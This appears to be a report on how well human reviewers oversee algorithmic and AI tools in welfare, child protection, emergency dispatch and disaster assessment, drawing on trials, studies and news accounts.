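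Selective adherence means following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, including stereotypes. A caseworker who distrusts foreigners might accept every high fraud score for a foreign applicant but look for reasons to dismiss the same score for a British one. Because she often overrides the software, her manager may think she reviews its advice critically. People can also favour advice they agree with without being prejudiced against any group. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed a mock system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement.

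Relying on a machine can also be sensible. If a program calculates pensions correctly 99 per cent of the time and an official with a calculator does so 95 per cent of the time, she should accept the program's answer unless she has evidence that it is wrong. She shows automation bias if she has such evidence, or could easily get it, and doesn't use it. The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it err, even though it is still more accurate than they are.

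How often reviewers agree with a system is weak evidence of how well they review. A reviewer who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may have caught the only five errors, or she may have rejected five correct recommendations and missed every error.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the wrong ones but also overturns 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 70 original errors and adds 45 new ones, for a total of 115 instead of 100. The office could still truthfully report that the reviewer saved 30 people from a wrong decision.

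Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that she overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

ec > (1 − e)f

which is the same as

c/f > (1 − e)/e

In the example e is 0.1, so she has to correct wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate at which she overturns right ones. She corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and overturns 5 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of only six. When there are two possible decisions, an office can apply the same test more simply by checking whether more than half of the overrides were right. In the example, only 30 of her 75 overrides were right.

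The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer would have to overturn wrong recommendations at more than 49 times the rate of right ones to reduce errors. But if at most 22 per cent of the flags on Universal Credit advances are right, at least 78 of every 100 automatic refusals based on them would be wrong, and a reviewer would reduce errors even if she overturned right refusals at three times the rate of wrong ones.

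An error count treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as nine, the reviewer's effect depends on which errors she corrected and which she made. If all 30 of her corrections restored money to entitled families and all 45 of her mistakes paid people who did not qualify, she prevented 270 units of harm and caused 45. If her corrections all stopped wrongful payments and her mistakes all refused entitled families, she prevented 30 units and caused 405.

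The assessment also depends on how the office would have performed without the software. The same reviewer working unaided might have made 200 mistakes, in which case 115 is an improvement on unaided staff but still worse than the software alone. Researchers can therefore report a success or a failure depending on which comparison they make.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The first version estimated two likelihoods, that someone would report a child again and that the authorities would place the child outside the home. Hotline staff saw a single score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. If the placement score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that staff should send an investigator. They could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

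A technical fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. Some live database queries returned zeros instead of the correct values, so hotline staff saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. The data covered 11,802 reports made between January 2015 and December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

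Staff took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Among cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after it, although the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent.

| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
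| Any "mandatory" label | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff seem to have recognised many of the families whose danger the software understated. They investigated cases that belonged in the mandatory range about as often when the placement score they saw was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared correctly. The investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and for 15 per cent of the rest.

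Staff were much worse at correcting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57 per cent of the families mistakenly labelled mandatory, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates below the highest scores. A screener who fears missing an abused child may find a needless visit acceptable, though it burdens the family. What the caller said, which the score did not include, may have justified some of these visits.

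The fault tested whether staff could catch one type of mistake. The software had misread records that staff could look up correctly, so a careful worker could notice that a family with a long history had a strangely low score. A correctly calculated score can also be misleading, and that is harder to catch because no record contradicts it. Some of the mismatches arose because information changed after the call, for example when someone else became the suspected abuser. The recalculated score may include facts nobody had when the software produced the original. The researchers think these changes had less effect than the zeros.

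The results are also old. Many staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and newer colleagues may not read the underlying records as well. The county introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018, according to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Later versions predict only removal from the home because, as the county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a family could get a high score for repeat reports without any serious abuse or neglect.

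### Racial gaps in the same county

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of screening decisions in Allegheny County and interviews with staff. It estimates that if the county had investigated families by score alone, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With staff deciding, the gap was 9 points. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for information the tool lacked.

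*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this result as workers reducing bias by overriding erroneous decisions. The data don't fully support that description, because a smaller racial gap doesn't show that each override was right. Workers could also shrink the gap by not visiting endangered Black children or by investigating white families for no reason.

Another objection is that the county never let the tool decide alone. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison purely theoretical. They instead compared decisions before and after the launch, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points.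 It also reduced the gap in removals from the home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in its success. Their study design depends on the two groups' investigation rates following similar trends until the launch, and the earlier data support this assumption. They found that false positives and false negatives fell for both groups, but they defined these errors by whether the authorities later removed the child, so any racial bias in removals would also affect this measure of accuracy.

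The two sets of findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with staff who had no tool. The gap in investigations could well have been smaller when staff used the tool than with either staff or the tool alone. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the effect came mostly from high-risk cases, where the tool recommended an investigation by default. In those cases, the gap probably narrowed because staff followed the tool more consistently, not because they caught its mistakes.

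### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 based on the chance that the authorities would remove the child within two years. For the rest, they worked as before. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers linked the children's records to statewide hospital data.

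The model was useful but far from perfect. Given one child who later went into foster care and one who did not, it ranked the first higher about 76 per cent of the time. It used the family's history but not the new allegation, which only the workers knew. The workers were completely free to disregard the score, though they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

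Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about one fewer for every 30 children. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper by Grimon and Mills put the reduction at 29 per cent. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect also improved (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds before the trial, but not this way of combining them. The trial had too few children to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

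The workers achieved this by choosing better within each range of scores, not by obeying the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of families with or without it, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, and about 6 per cent when teams did not. With the tool, the children teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, although that result is statistically weak.

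The teams' notes suggest an explanation. With the score available, workers mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often. The software had already summarised the family's history, so they could focus on how the new allegation fitted with it. The trial cannot rule out that a general reminder to think about family history would have had some of the same effect.

The trial was designed to test whether the model helps workers. To estimate whether workers improve on the model's decisions, the researchers had to simulate letting it decide alone, because state law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score. They did this by selecting the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the model's favour, that children chosen only by the workers would have done no worse without an investigation. Under realistic assumptions about the benefits of an investigation,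 the actual teams did slightly better than the simulated model, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The teams also produced smaller gaps in investigation rates than the model would have, especially for Hispanic and low-income children. Only about 170 of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about the disparity at issue in Allegheny County.

### Newer results from other counties

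A second randomised trial, covering 4,752 child-protection referrals over 14 months, also had favourable results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score for each case. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps.

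These supervisors did follow high scores, unlike the Colorado teams. The increase in foster care is a serious harm if some placements were unnecessary, and later reports may have fallen partly because those children no longer lived with the adults whom callers had reported. Still, the Colorado result seems less likely to be due to chance now that two randomised trials have found effects in the same direction.

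A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found much smaller effects. It compared morning and afternoon decisions in a large county in the western United States, where a technical limitation let screening teams see the score only in morning meetings. It used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. The score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, but not higher-risk ones. These small effects faded over time.

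This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Morning teams investigated 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, partly because different people report at different times of day. The researchers also lacked reliable labels for morning and afternoon meetings before the tool's launch. Still, because the effect faded, an evaluation that covers only the first few months could overstate how much staff will use a tool later.

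### Experiments with officials and professionals

Experiments with invented cases let researchers control more precisely what people see. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three such experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people assessed teachers after seeing a prediction of poor performance that other evidence contradicted. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

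The experiment shows only that participants deferred no more to a computer's advice than to the same advice from another source. It doesn't show that they checked the advice well, because people who deferred too much to both sources would have produced the same result.

The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a minority stereotyped as less capable. They did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. For a benefits office, this is more worrying than general gullibility, because reviewers would correct mistakes that harm some groups but not those that harm others.

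The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and this time selective adherence did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways or guessed what the experiment was about. If the scandal was the reason, its effect could wear off as people forget it.

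*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory system's advice as often as the fair one's, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. The fair system made their choices less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had some effect.

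In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. A benefits office differs from a bank in its duties and in what its staff know about each case, so this is only indirect evidence about welfare. But the experiment points to a problem any office could have. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so a reviewer who sees one reasonable-looking refusal at a time may be unable to notice it. An analyst could find it quickly by comparing all the decisions in a spreadsheet.

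### Polish job centres

From 2014, Poland's public employment offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. An official interviewed each person and entered the answers into software, which calculated a profile that the official could change. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that officials changed fewer than one in 100. The reasons included lack of time, fear of how superiors would react and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

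Officials who changed few profiles could have corrected only a few mistakes, which would be fine if the profiles were nearly always right. But if 100 of 1,000 profiles were wrong and officials changed fewer than ten, more than 90 would still be wrong even if every change was correct. The count also excludes cases where an official got the profile she wanted by recording an answer differently.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that researchers have paid too much attention to the limits of human thinking, such as automation bias. Drawing on interviews and other data about the Polish system, she groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An official who thinks a profile is wrong may leave it unchanged because she correctly expects trouble for changing it, and training about cognitive bias would not help her.

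### Why the results differ

Much of the success in child protection came from workers knowing something important that the software did not. Allegheny's staff could consult the correct records and the caller's account, and the Colorado tool deliberately left out the new allegation. A reviewer who sees only the data behind the score can repeat the calculation but is unlikely to discover that it misjudges a particular family. Independent information is not enough, though, because the Polish officials had met the unemployed person face to face and still changed almost nothing.

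They also said they lacked time. In Colorado, nearly all the benefit came from the quarter of discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes, and from cases in which workers' notes expressed uncertainty. These were presumably the difficult cases, so longer meetings might not have helped with the rest. Still, the finding suggests that an office with limited staff should let them spend longer on unclear cases instead of giving every file the same few minutes. Emergency dispatchers in a Danish trial received computer alerts during live calls, so they could not set a case aside to think about it.

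Caseload affects reviewers' habits as well as the time they have for each file. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own experiments that people rely more over time on systems that give direct answers. When the system later made mistakes, these people were worse at noticing even obvious ones. He argues that productivity targets strengthen this habit. That fits the Polish case, though he did not test it in a welfare office. The teams in the western county screened reports only a few times a month alongside their main work, which might protect them from the monotony of full-time reviewing but also gives them less practice.

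Staff may also appear to be using good judgement when they reject recommendations only because the agency lacks investigators. Allegheny investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no capacity for more. If an agency can investigate only 45 families and the software recommends 55, staff must reject ten recommendations even if all 55 are sound.

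Having to justify an override can make people more careful or just more obedient. Staff in Allegheny needed a supervisor's approval to close a mandatory case, but they still closed about a third of them. The supervisor there was a second person looking at the case, whereas officials in Poland feared that their superiors would see a change of profile as misconduct. Allegheny staff needed approval to reject a high score but not a low one, which may partly explain why they corrected underestimates so much better than overestimates.

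Reviewers almost everywhere get poor feedback on their decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to families afterwards, whether or not an investigator visited. The screeners could still notice when a score conflicted with the records, but they could not find out whether they were too quick to dismiss warnings about babies, for example. Benefits offices have the same problem, because a caseworker who refuses an honest applicant may never hear of that person again.

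An office could test its reviewers by mixing in some recommendations that it knows to be wrong and stopping those cases before they affect anyone. If reviewers corrected 15 of 50 planted errors, the office would estimate c at 30 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because errors that are easier to spot would make this estimate too high. To estimate f, the office could have experienced colleagues decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the software's advice or the first reviewer's decision.

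The results on human review are mixed. The Polish offices and the hiring experiment support Ben Green's criticism of relying on it as a safeguard, but in Allegheny County, experienced staff with their own sources of information did catch serious mistakes. A new benefits office with hurried staff and a single screen of data has little reason to expect the same.

### Language models in casework

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores, but agencies are now trying language models, which read and write text. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1, a language model that can run on an agency's own computers, to find case notes describing progress towards each family's agreed goals.

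The tools could help workers see whether a case was moving forward. They failed when understanding the notes required a social worker's judgement, which is where the practitioners most wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. The researchers tested how well the tools read notes, but not whether busy caseworkers would notice the errors.

Checking a summary is a different task from checking a score. A worker who has to read 80 pages of notes to verify a one-page summary saves no time, but if she reads only the summary, she loses the independent information that helped the staff in Allegheny County. She might question an invented fact because she can see it in the summary. But if the model leaves out the one visit at which a child seemed afraid of his stepfather, she would have no reason to look for it from reading the summary.

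An agency could have the model link each statement to the original note, which makes false statements quicker to check but does little to reveal omissions. To find those, someone has to compare a random sample of complete files with their summaries. The worker who knows the family may also remember a visit that the summary left out, but a colleague who takes over the case will not, so the agency should have her read the original notes at least once before she relies on the summary.

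## Oversight when minutes count

A caseworker can put a difficult file aside until the afternoon, but an emergency dispatcher who stops to check a decision delays help for a patient who may be getting worse. Review can then harm the people it is meant to protect, so the service has to weigh the harm a check prevents against the harm the delay causes.

### When a check costs more than it saves

Let e be the share of a system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, H the harm of an uncaught error and D the harm that the delay does in each case. Reviewing every case is worth the delay only if

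e × c × H > D

Suppose call-sorting software is wrong 5 per cent of the time (e = 0.05), a reviewer catches half of its errors (c = 0.5) and each uncaught error does 40 units of harm (H = 40). The review prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1 unit of harm per call. If waiting for the review does half a unit of harm per call (D = 0.5), the centre should review every call. If waiting does 2 units (D = 2), the review causes twice as much harm as it prevents. Over 1,000 calls, the reviewer corrects 25 errors but also delays 950 calls that the software had sorted correctly.

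A quick check can do more good than a thorough one when delay causes harm. Suppose that errors would do 2 units of harm if nobody caught them, and that each minute of waiting does 0.5 units. A one-minute check that catches half the errors prevents 1 unit of harm and causes 0.5, a net benefit of 0.5. A three-minute check that catches 80 per cent prevents 1.6 units but causes 1.5, a net benefit of 0.1.

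The centre can also choose to review only some calls. With D = 2, a review is worthwhile only where the chance of an error is above 2/(0.5 × 40), or 10 per cent. Reviewers could take the calls where the software's confidence is lowest, provided its errors are concentrated there.

The test assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn 2 per cent of the correct ones, and those mistakes are equally harmful, they add 0.95 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.76 units of harm per call. That leaves a benefit of 0.24 units, and the review is no longer worthwhile even at D = 0.5.

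Nobody can measure H and D exactly, and both tend to rise with urgency. In a cardiac arrest, a wrong decision and a slow one can both be fatal, so urgency alone isn't enough to decide whether to check a decision. D also has to include the effect on people further back in the queue, who wait longer whenever a dispatcher spends an extra minute on a call.

A dispatch centre can avoid much of the delay from human review by acting first and checking afterwards. An ambulance can set off at once and turn back if a reviewer finds that nobody needs it. This doesn't delay the patient's care, but the crew is unavailable to others until it turns back. The approach doesn't work for withholding help, because a review that starts after a refusal leaves the patient waiting.

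Software can also do the checking while a person decides. The dispatcher carries on with the call, so D is close to zero. The benefit depends on whether she acts on a warning.

### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood, can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise more cardiac arrests. The software analysed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or recorded the alert without showing it.

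The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. The researchers then used the national cardiac arrest register to find out which patients had actually had a cardiac arrest. After they removed false alerts and calls that didn't fit the trial, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, 654 cases remained.

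| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and dispatchers with the alert were no faster. Yet across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. In the group that saw alerts, the alert came an average of 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

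The alert could not have helped much, which partly explains the disappointing result. Dispatchers who saw no alert missed only 32 of 336 arrests, so even perfect obedience to the alert would have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial's size around a difference of 10 points, and they got 654 cases instead of the 712 they wanted. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but cannot exclude a modest one.

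Dispatchers also had reason to distrust the alerts, because 82 per cent of those assigned to be shown were false. As with flags for benefit fraud, false alerts were common because the event was rare, with cardiac arrests making up only 0.7 per cent of calls. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers better to act on alerts. They also suggested that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at handling calls without them, which would make the two groups look more alike.

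The software in Copenhagen also had no information that the dispatcher lacked, because both depended on the same conversation. Allegheny County's hotline staff, by contrast, knew things that the score did not reflect. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later study of the Copenhagen software's errors. In that study, missed cardiac arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers, all of which would mislead many dispatchers too.

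It is unclear whether dispatchers should have obeyed every alert. If both groups had seen all the alerts and followed them, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest. That is about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest recognised. Missing an arrest may well be more than 28 times as bad as sending a crew needlessly, and the extra journeys would have increased urgent ambulance dispatches by only 2.7 per cent. But vehicles with a doctor on board are scarcer than ambulances, and on a busy night one of those needless journeys could delay help for someone else. The service has to weigh these risks and set a policy, because a dispatcher can't do so in the 20 seconds after an alert.

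### A later trial in Sweden

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in medical dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. They found 18, of which only two were randomised trials. One was the Copenhagen trial. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) describe the other in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. That trial took place in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland between 2021 and 2024.

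The Swedish software instead helped dispatchers decide which waiting patient should get the next ambulance. Nurses had already judged that these patients needed an ambulance but not urgently, and there were more patients waiting than ambulances available. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients in the software. For a random half of these comparisons, the software marked the patient it considered most at risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses and chose a patient. Afterwards, the researchers checked whether the first ambulance had gone to the patient whose vital signs were worst on a standard hospital score.

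Dispatchers used the software in half of 1,245 situations. They chose correctly in 68.3 per cent of that half and in 62.5 per cent of the other. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7 per cent of the time, partly because ties counted as correct. Telephone triage of these patients is therefore difficult with or without software, but the tool nearly doubled the dispatchers' small advantage over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points.

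The evidence for that improvement is weak. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues say that a different random seed in their method for filling in missing vital signs could put the result on either side of the threshold. They stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated a comparison when the software's answer did not appear, which suggests they wanted its advice but makes the trial's results less reliable. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

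Swedish dispatchers followed the software in 81 per cent of cases. An estimated 72.2 per cent of their choices would have been correct if they had always followed it, so by this measure their overrides lowered accuracy overall. The measure covers only vital signs, though, and a dispatch nurse may have had a good reason to send the ambulance to a patient in severe pain whose pulse and breathing were normal. The software also displayed its confidence level. Its high-confidence choices were correct considerably more often, but dispatchers followed them at almost the same rate as the others.

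Two differences may explain why these dispatchers used the advice when those in Copenhagen largely did not. The Swedish dispatchers asked the software for advice when they had to choose, and it did not interrupt a conversation with a frightened caller. They also had more time. The chosen patients waited about half an hour for an ambulance to be dispatched, so a minute's discussion with a nurse added little to D. The Swedish task is therefore better suited to case-by-case human review than a cardiac arrest call, but the trial does not show how such software would perform with patients in immediate danger.

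### Crash calls in New Orleans

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the 911 service in New Orleans, uses software to take some calls out of the queue. When a car crashes at rush hour, dozens of passing drivers may report it, and someone with chest pains has to wait behind them. The software answers only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash the centre already knows about, according to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026).

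The automated system asks whether the caller is phoning about the accident at that location. Callers who give any answer other than "yes" go back into the queue to speak to a person. Those who say "yes" are told that the centre knows about the crash and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more to report. Otherwise, they may hang up.

Many people first heard a more alarming account of this. Shreveport Times' *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (2026) reported that AI was now answering the city's emergency calls and that the agency was testing a new tool. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that worried residents called the mayor's office and city council members. OPCD replied that it had used the software for two years and only for calls about crashes, and it denied replacing staff in *No,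 New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI*. The newspaper rewrote the article (the version by Tyler) and later apologised.

The design is cautious because the software cannot send a caller away unless the caller confirms that the crash is the one the centre already knows about. It also reduces the delay for other callers. For every 20 calls about one crash, the software handles 15 to 18, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. If an operator needed a minute for each call, that would free at least 15 minutes of operator time for other emergencies.

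However, it makes the caller the main safeguard. A driver who sees a second collision 150 metres from the first may assume the software is referring to that one, say "yes" and hang up. Someone in shock may not take in the instruction to stay on the line. Two academics at Tulane University told IBTimes UK that the service does not explicitly tell callers they are talking to an AI system, so a caller may also overestimate how much the system has understood.

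OPCD says it audited every call during the trial phase and that the system processed 100 per cent of them properly, but it did not explain what "properly" meant. If "properly" meant that the software followed its script, the audit would have missed the driver who hung up too soon. OPCD keeps recordings of all the calls, so it could check whether people who hung up phoned again, or whether crews found a second crash nearby.

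### Diverted medical calls in Seattle

Seattle's fire department uses software for the riskier task of helping to decide who does not need an ambulance straight away. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that software from the Danish company Corti listens to all of the city's 911 medical calls. Since December 2023 it has sent dispatchers a message when it rates a call as suitable for a nurse line. Nurses at a call centre in Texas then offer alternatives such as telemedicine or a visit to a clinic.

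The department did not tell callers or the public about the practice, and confirmed it only in May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking. It had not assessed the software under the city's surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice.

A dispatcher still makes every decision, and the department says it does not penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. That is an important protection, but mistakes have very different consequences than in Copenhagen, where a false cardiac arrest alert sends an unneeded ambulance. A false prompt in Seattle can take an ambulance away from someone who needs it. Callers on the nurse line lose the usual guarantee of a fast ambulance and may wait for hours, and the city does not track how long. In 2022, before the prompts existed, a retired woman named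 Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher sent her to the nurse line. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment, and her estate is suing.

Corti credited its technology with a 50 per cent increase in calls sent to the nurse line, but the department later corrected the figure to 32 per cent. Neither number shows whether the dispatchers were right to divert those calls. If they used to divert 100 calls a week and now divert 132, the extra 32 callers might all have been better off with a nurse, or several might have needed an ambulance. The department has no figures on how the software has affected callers.

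The prompts also failed to make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, which Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped they would do. Dispatchers apparently kept following their own judgement, or at least their own habits. Sayre nevertheless said in 2025 that the work had shown the system could function and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

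The department could test this before it expands the system. It could hide the prompt for a random half of the calls that trigger it, as the Copenhagen researchers did, and compare how many callers in each half went on to need emergency treatment. Even without a trial, it could have a clinician phone a sample of diverted callers within the hour, which would not delay any ambulances and might get one to a caller sooner.

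### Drone surveys after a hurricane

After a disaster, a delay of several hours may be acceptable, but the volume of images makes review difficult. Drone teams at recent American disasters collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, often too much to send over a damaged network. People had to carry the data to decision-makers, who saw it at least a day late. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a model that speeds up assessment by grading the damage to each building from the images.

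The model assigns each pixel of a building one of five damage classes, then combines these into one grade for the building. Manzini and colleagues trained it on 17,624 labelled buildings from four hurricanes, a volcanic eruption and the collapse of an apartment block. They tested it on 4,092 buildings from four other disasters, including a wildfire and a tornado outbreak. Using new disasters is a more demanding test than holding back some houses from the same hurricane, and it is closer to how the model is used in practice.

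They measured accuracy with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five damage classes, so rare kinds of damage count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of buildings the model puts in the class that belong there, and R is the share of buildings belonging to the class that the model identifies. The best model scored 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. If its F1 score for destroyed houses were 0.554, with P and R equal, it would miss nearly half of them, and nearly half of the houses it labeled destroyed would not have been destroyed.

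A new disaster nearly always differs from the training data. Fire leaves different marks from floodwater, and a storm may strike a region with different roofs and building materials. Survey conditions also change. During hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida, each pixel in the drone images covered from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres of ground, and the model did worse as a result. The maps used to locate buildings did not always line up with the images. Misalignment reduced performance by at least 39 per cent, so people had to correct the maps by hand.

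Members of the research team ran the model remotely during both hurricanes. It graded 415 buildings in a total of about 18 minutes, and the team inspected all the results before passing them to emergency managers. The overseers understood the model and had practical experience of disasters, so they were better qualified for the job than most reviewers of benefit claims. Manzini and colleagues regard human oversight as the only practical safeguard for now. They have not yet measured whether the system improved the response.

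This level of checking was reasonable under the delay test. If one person needs a minute per building, 415 buildings take about seven hours, which is still shorter than a wait of a day or more. Checking 20,000 damaged buildings in a city would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 people. Manzini and colleagues accept that a system is not sustainable if their own team has to watch over it. In a city that size, an agency could release a provisional map immediately and have people check a random sample, as well as the districts where a wrong grade would change which streets get help first.

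Emergency managers may not do this checking themselves. The researchers trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies and were surprised to get only one question about how they had evaluated the model. The practitioners cared more about whether the results would fit their existing software and speed up decisions. Even a careful inspector sees only the same aerial image as the model, and assessments from the ground sometimes disagree with those from the air. The inspector and the model may both miss the damage to a house that has an intact roof but a metre of water in the kitchen.

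### Making the hard choices beforehand

An emergency service can do much of its judging before anyone calls. A group that spends three months on a triage rule adds no delay to any call, and one correction to the rule improves thousands of later decisions. The Swedish dispatch centres work this way. Software with fixed rules guides the nurse through the questions and suggests a priority, and the centres usually keep an ambulance free for the next urgent call. A patient with a lower priority may therefore wait while an ambulance stands ready. The organisation decided beforehand whether that is fair, so the dispatcher doesn't have to decide it on each call.

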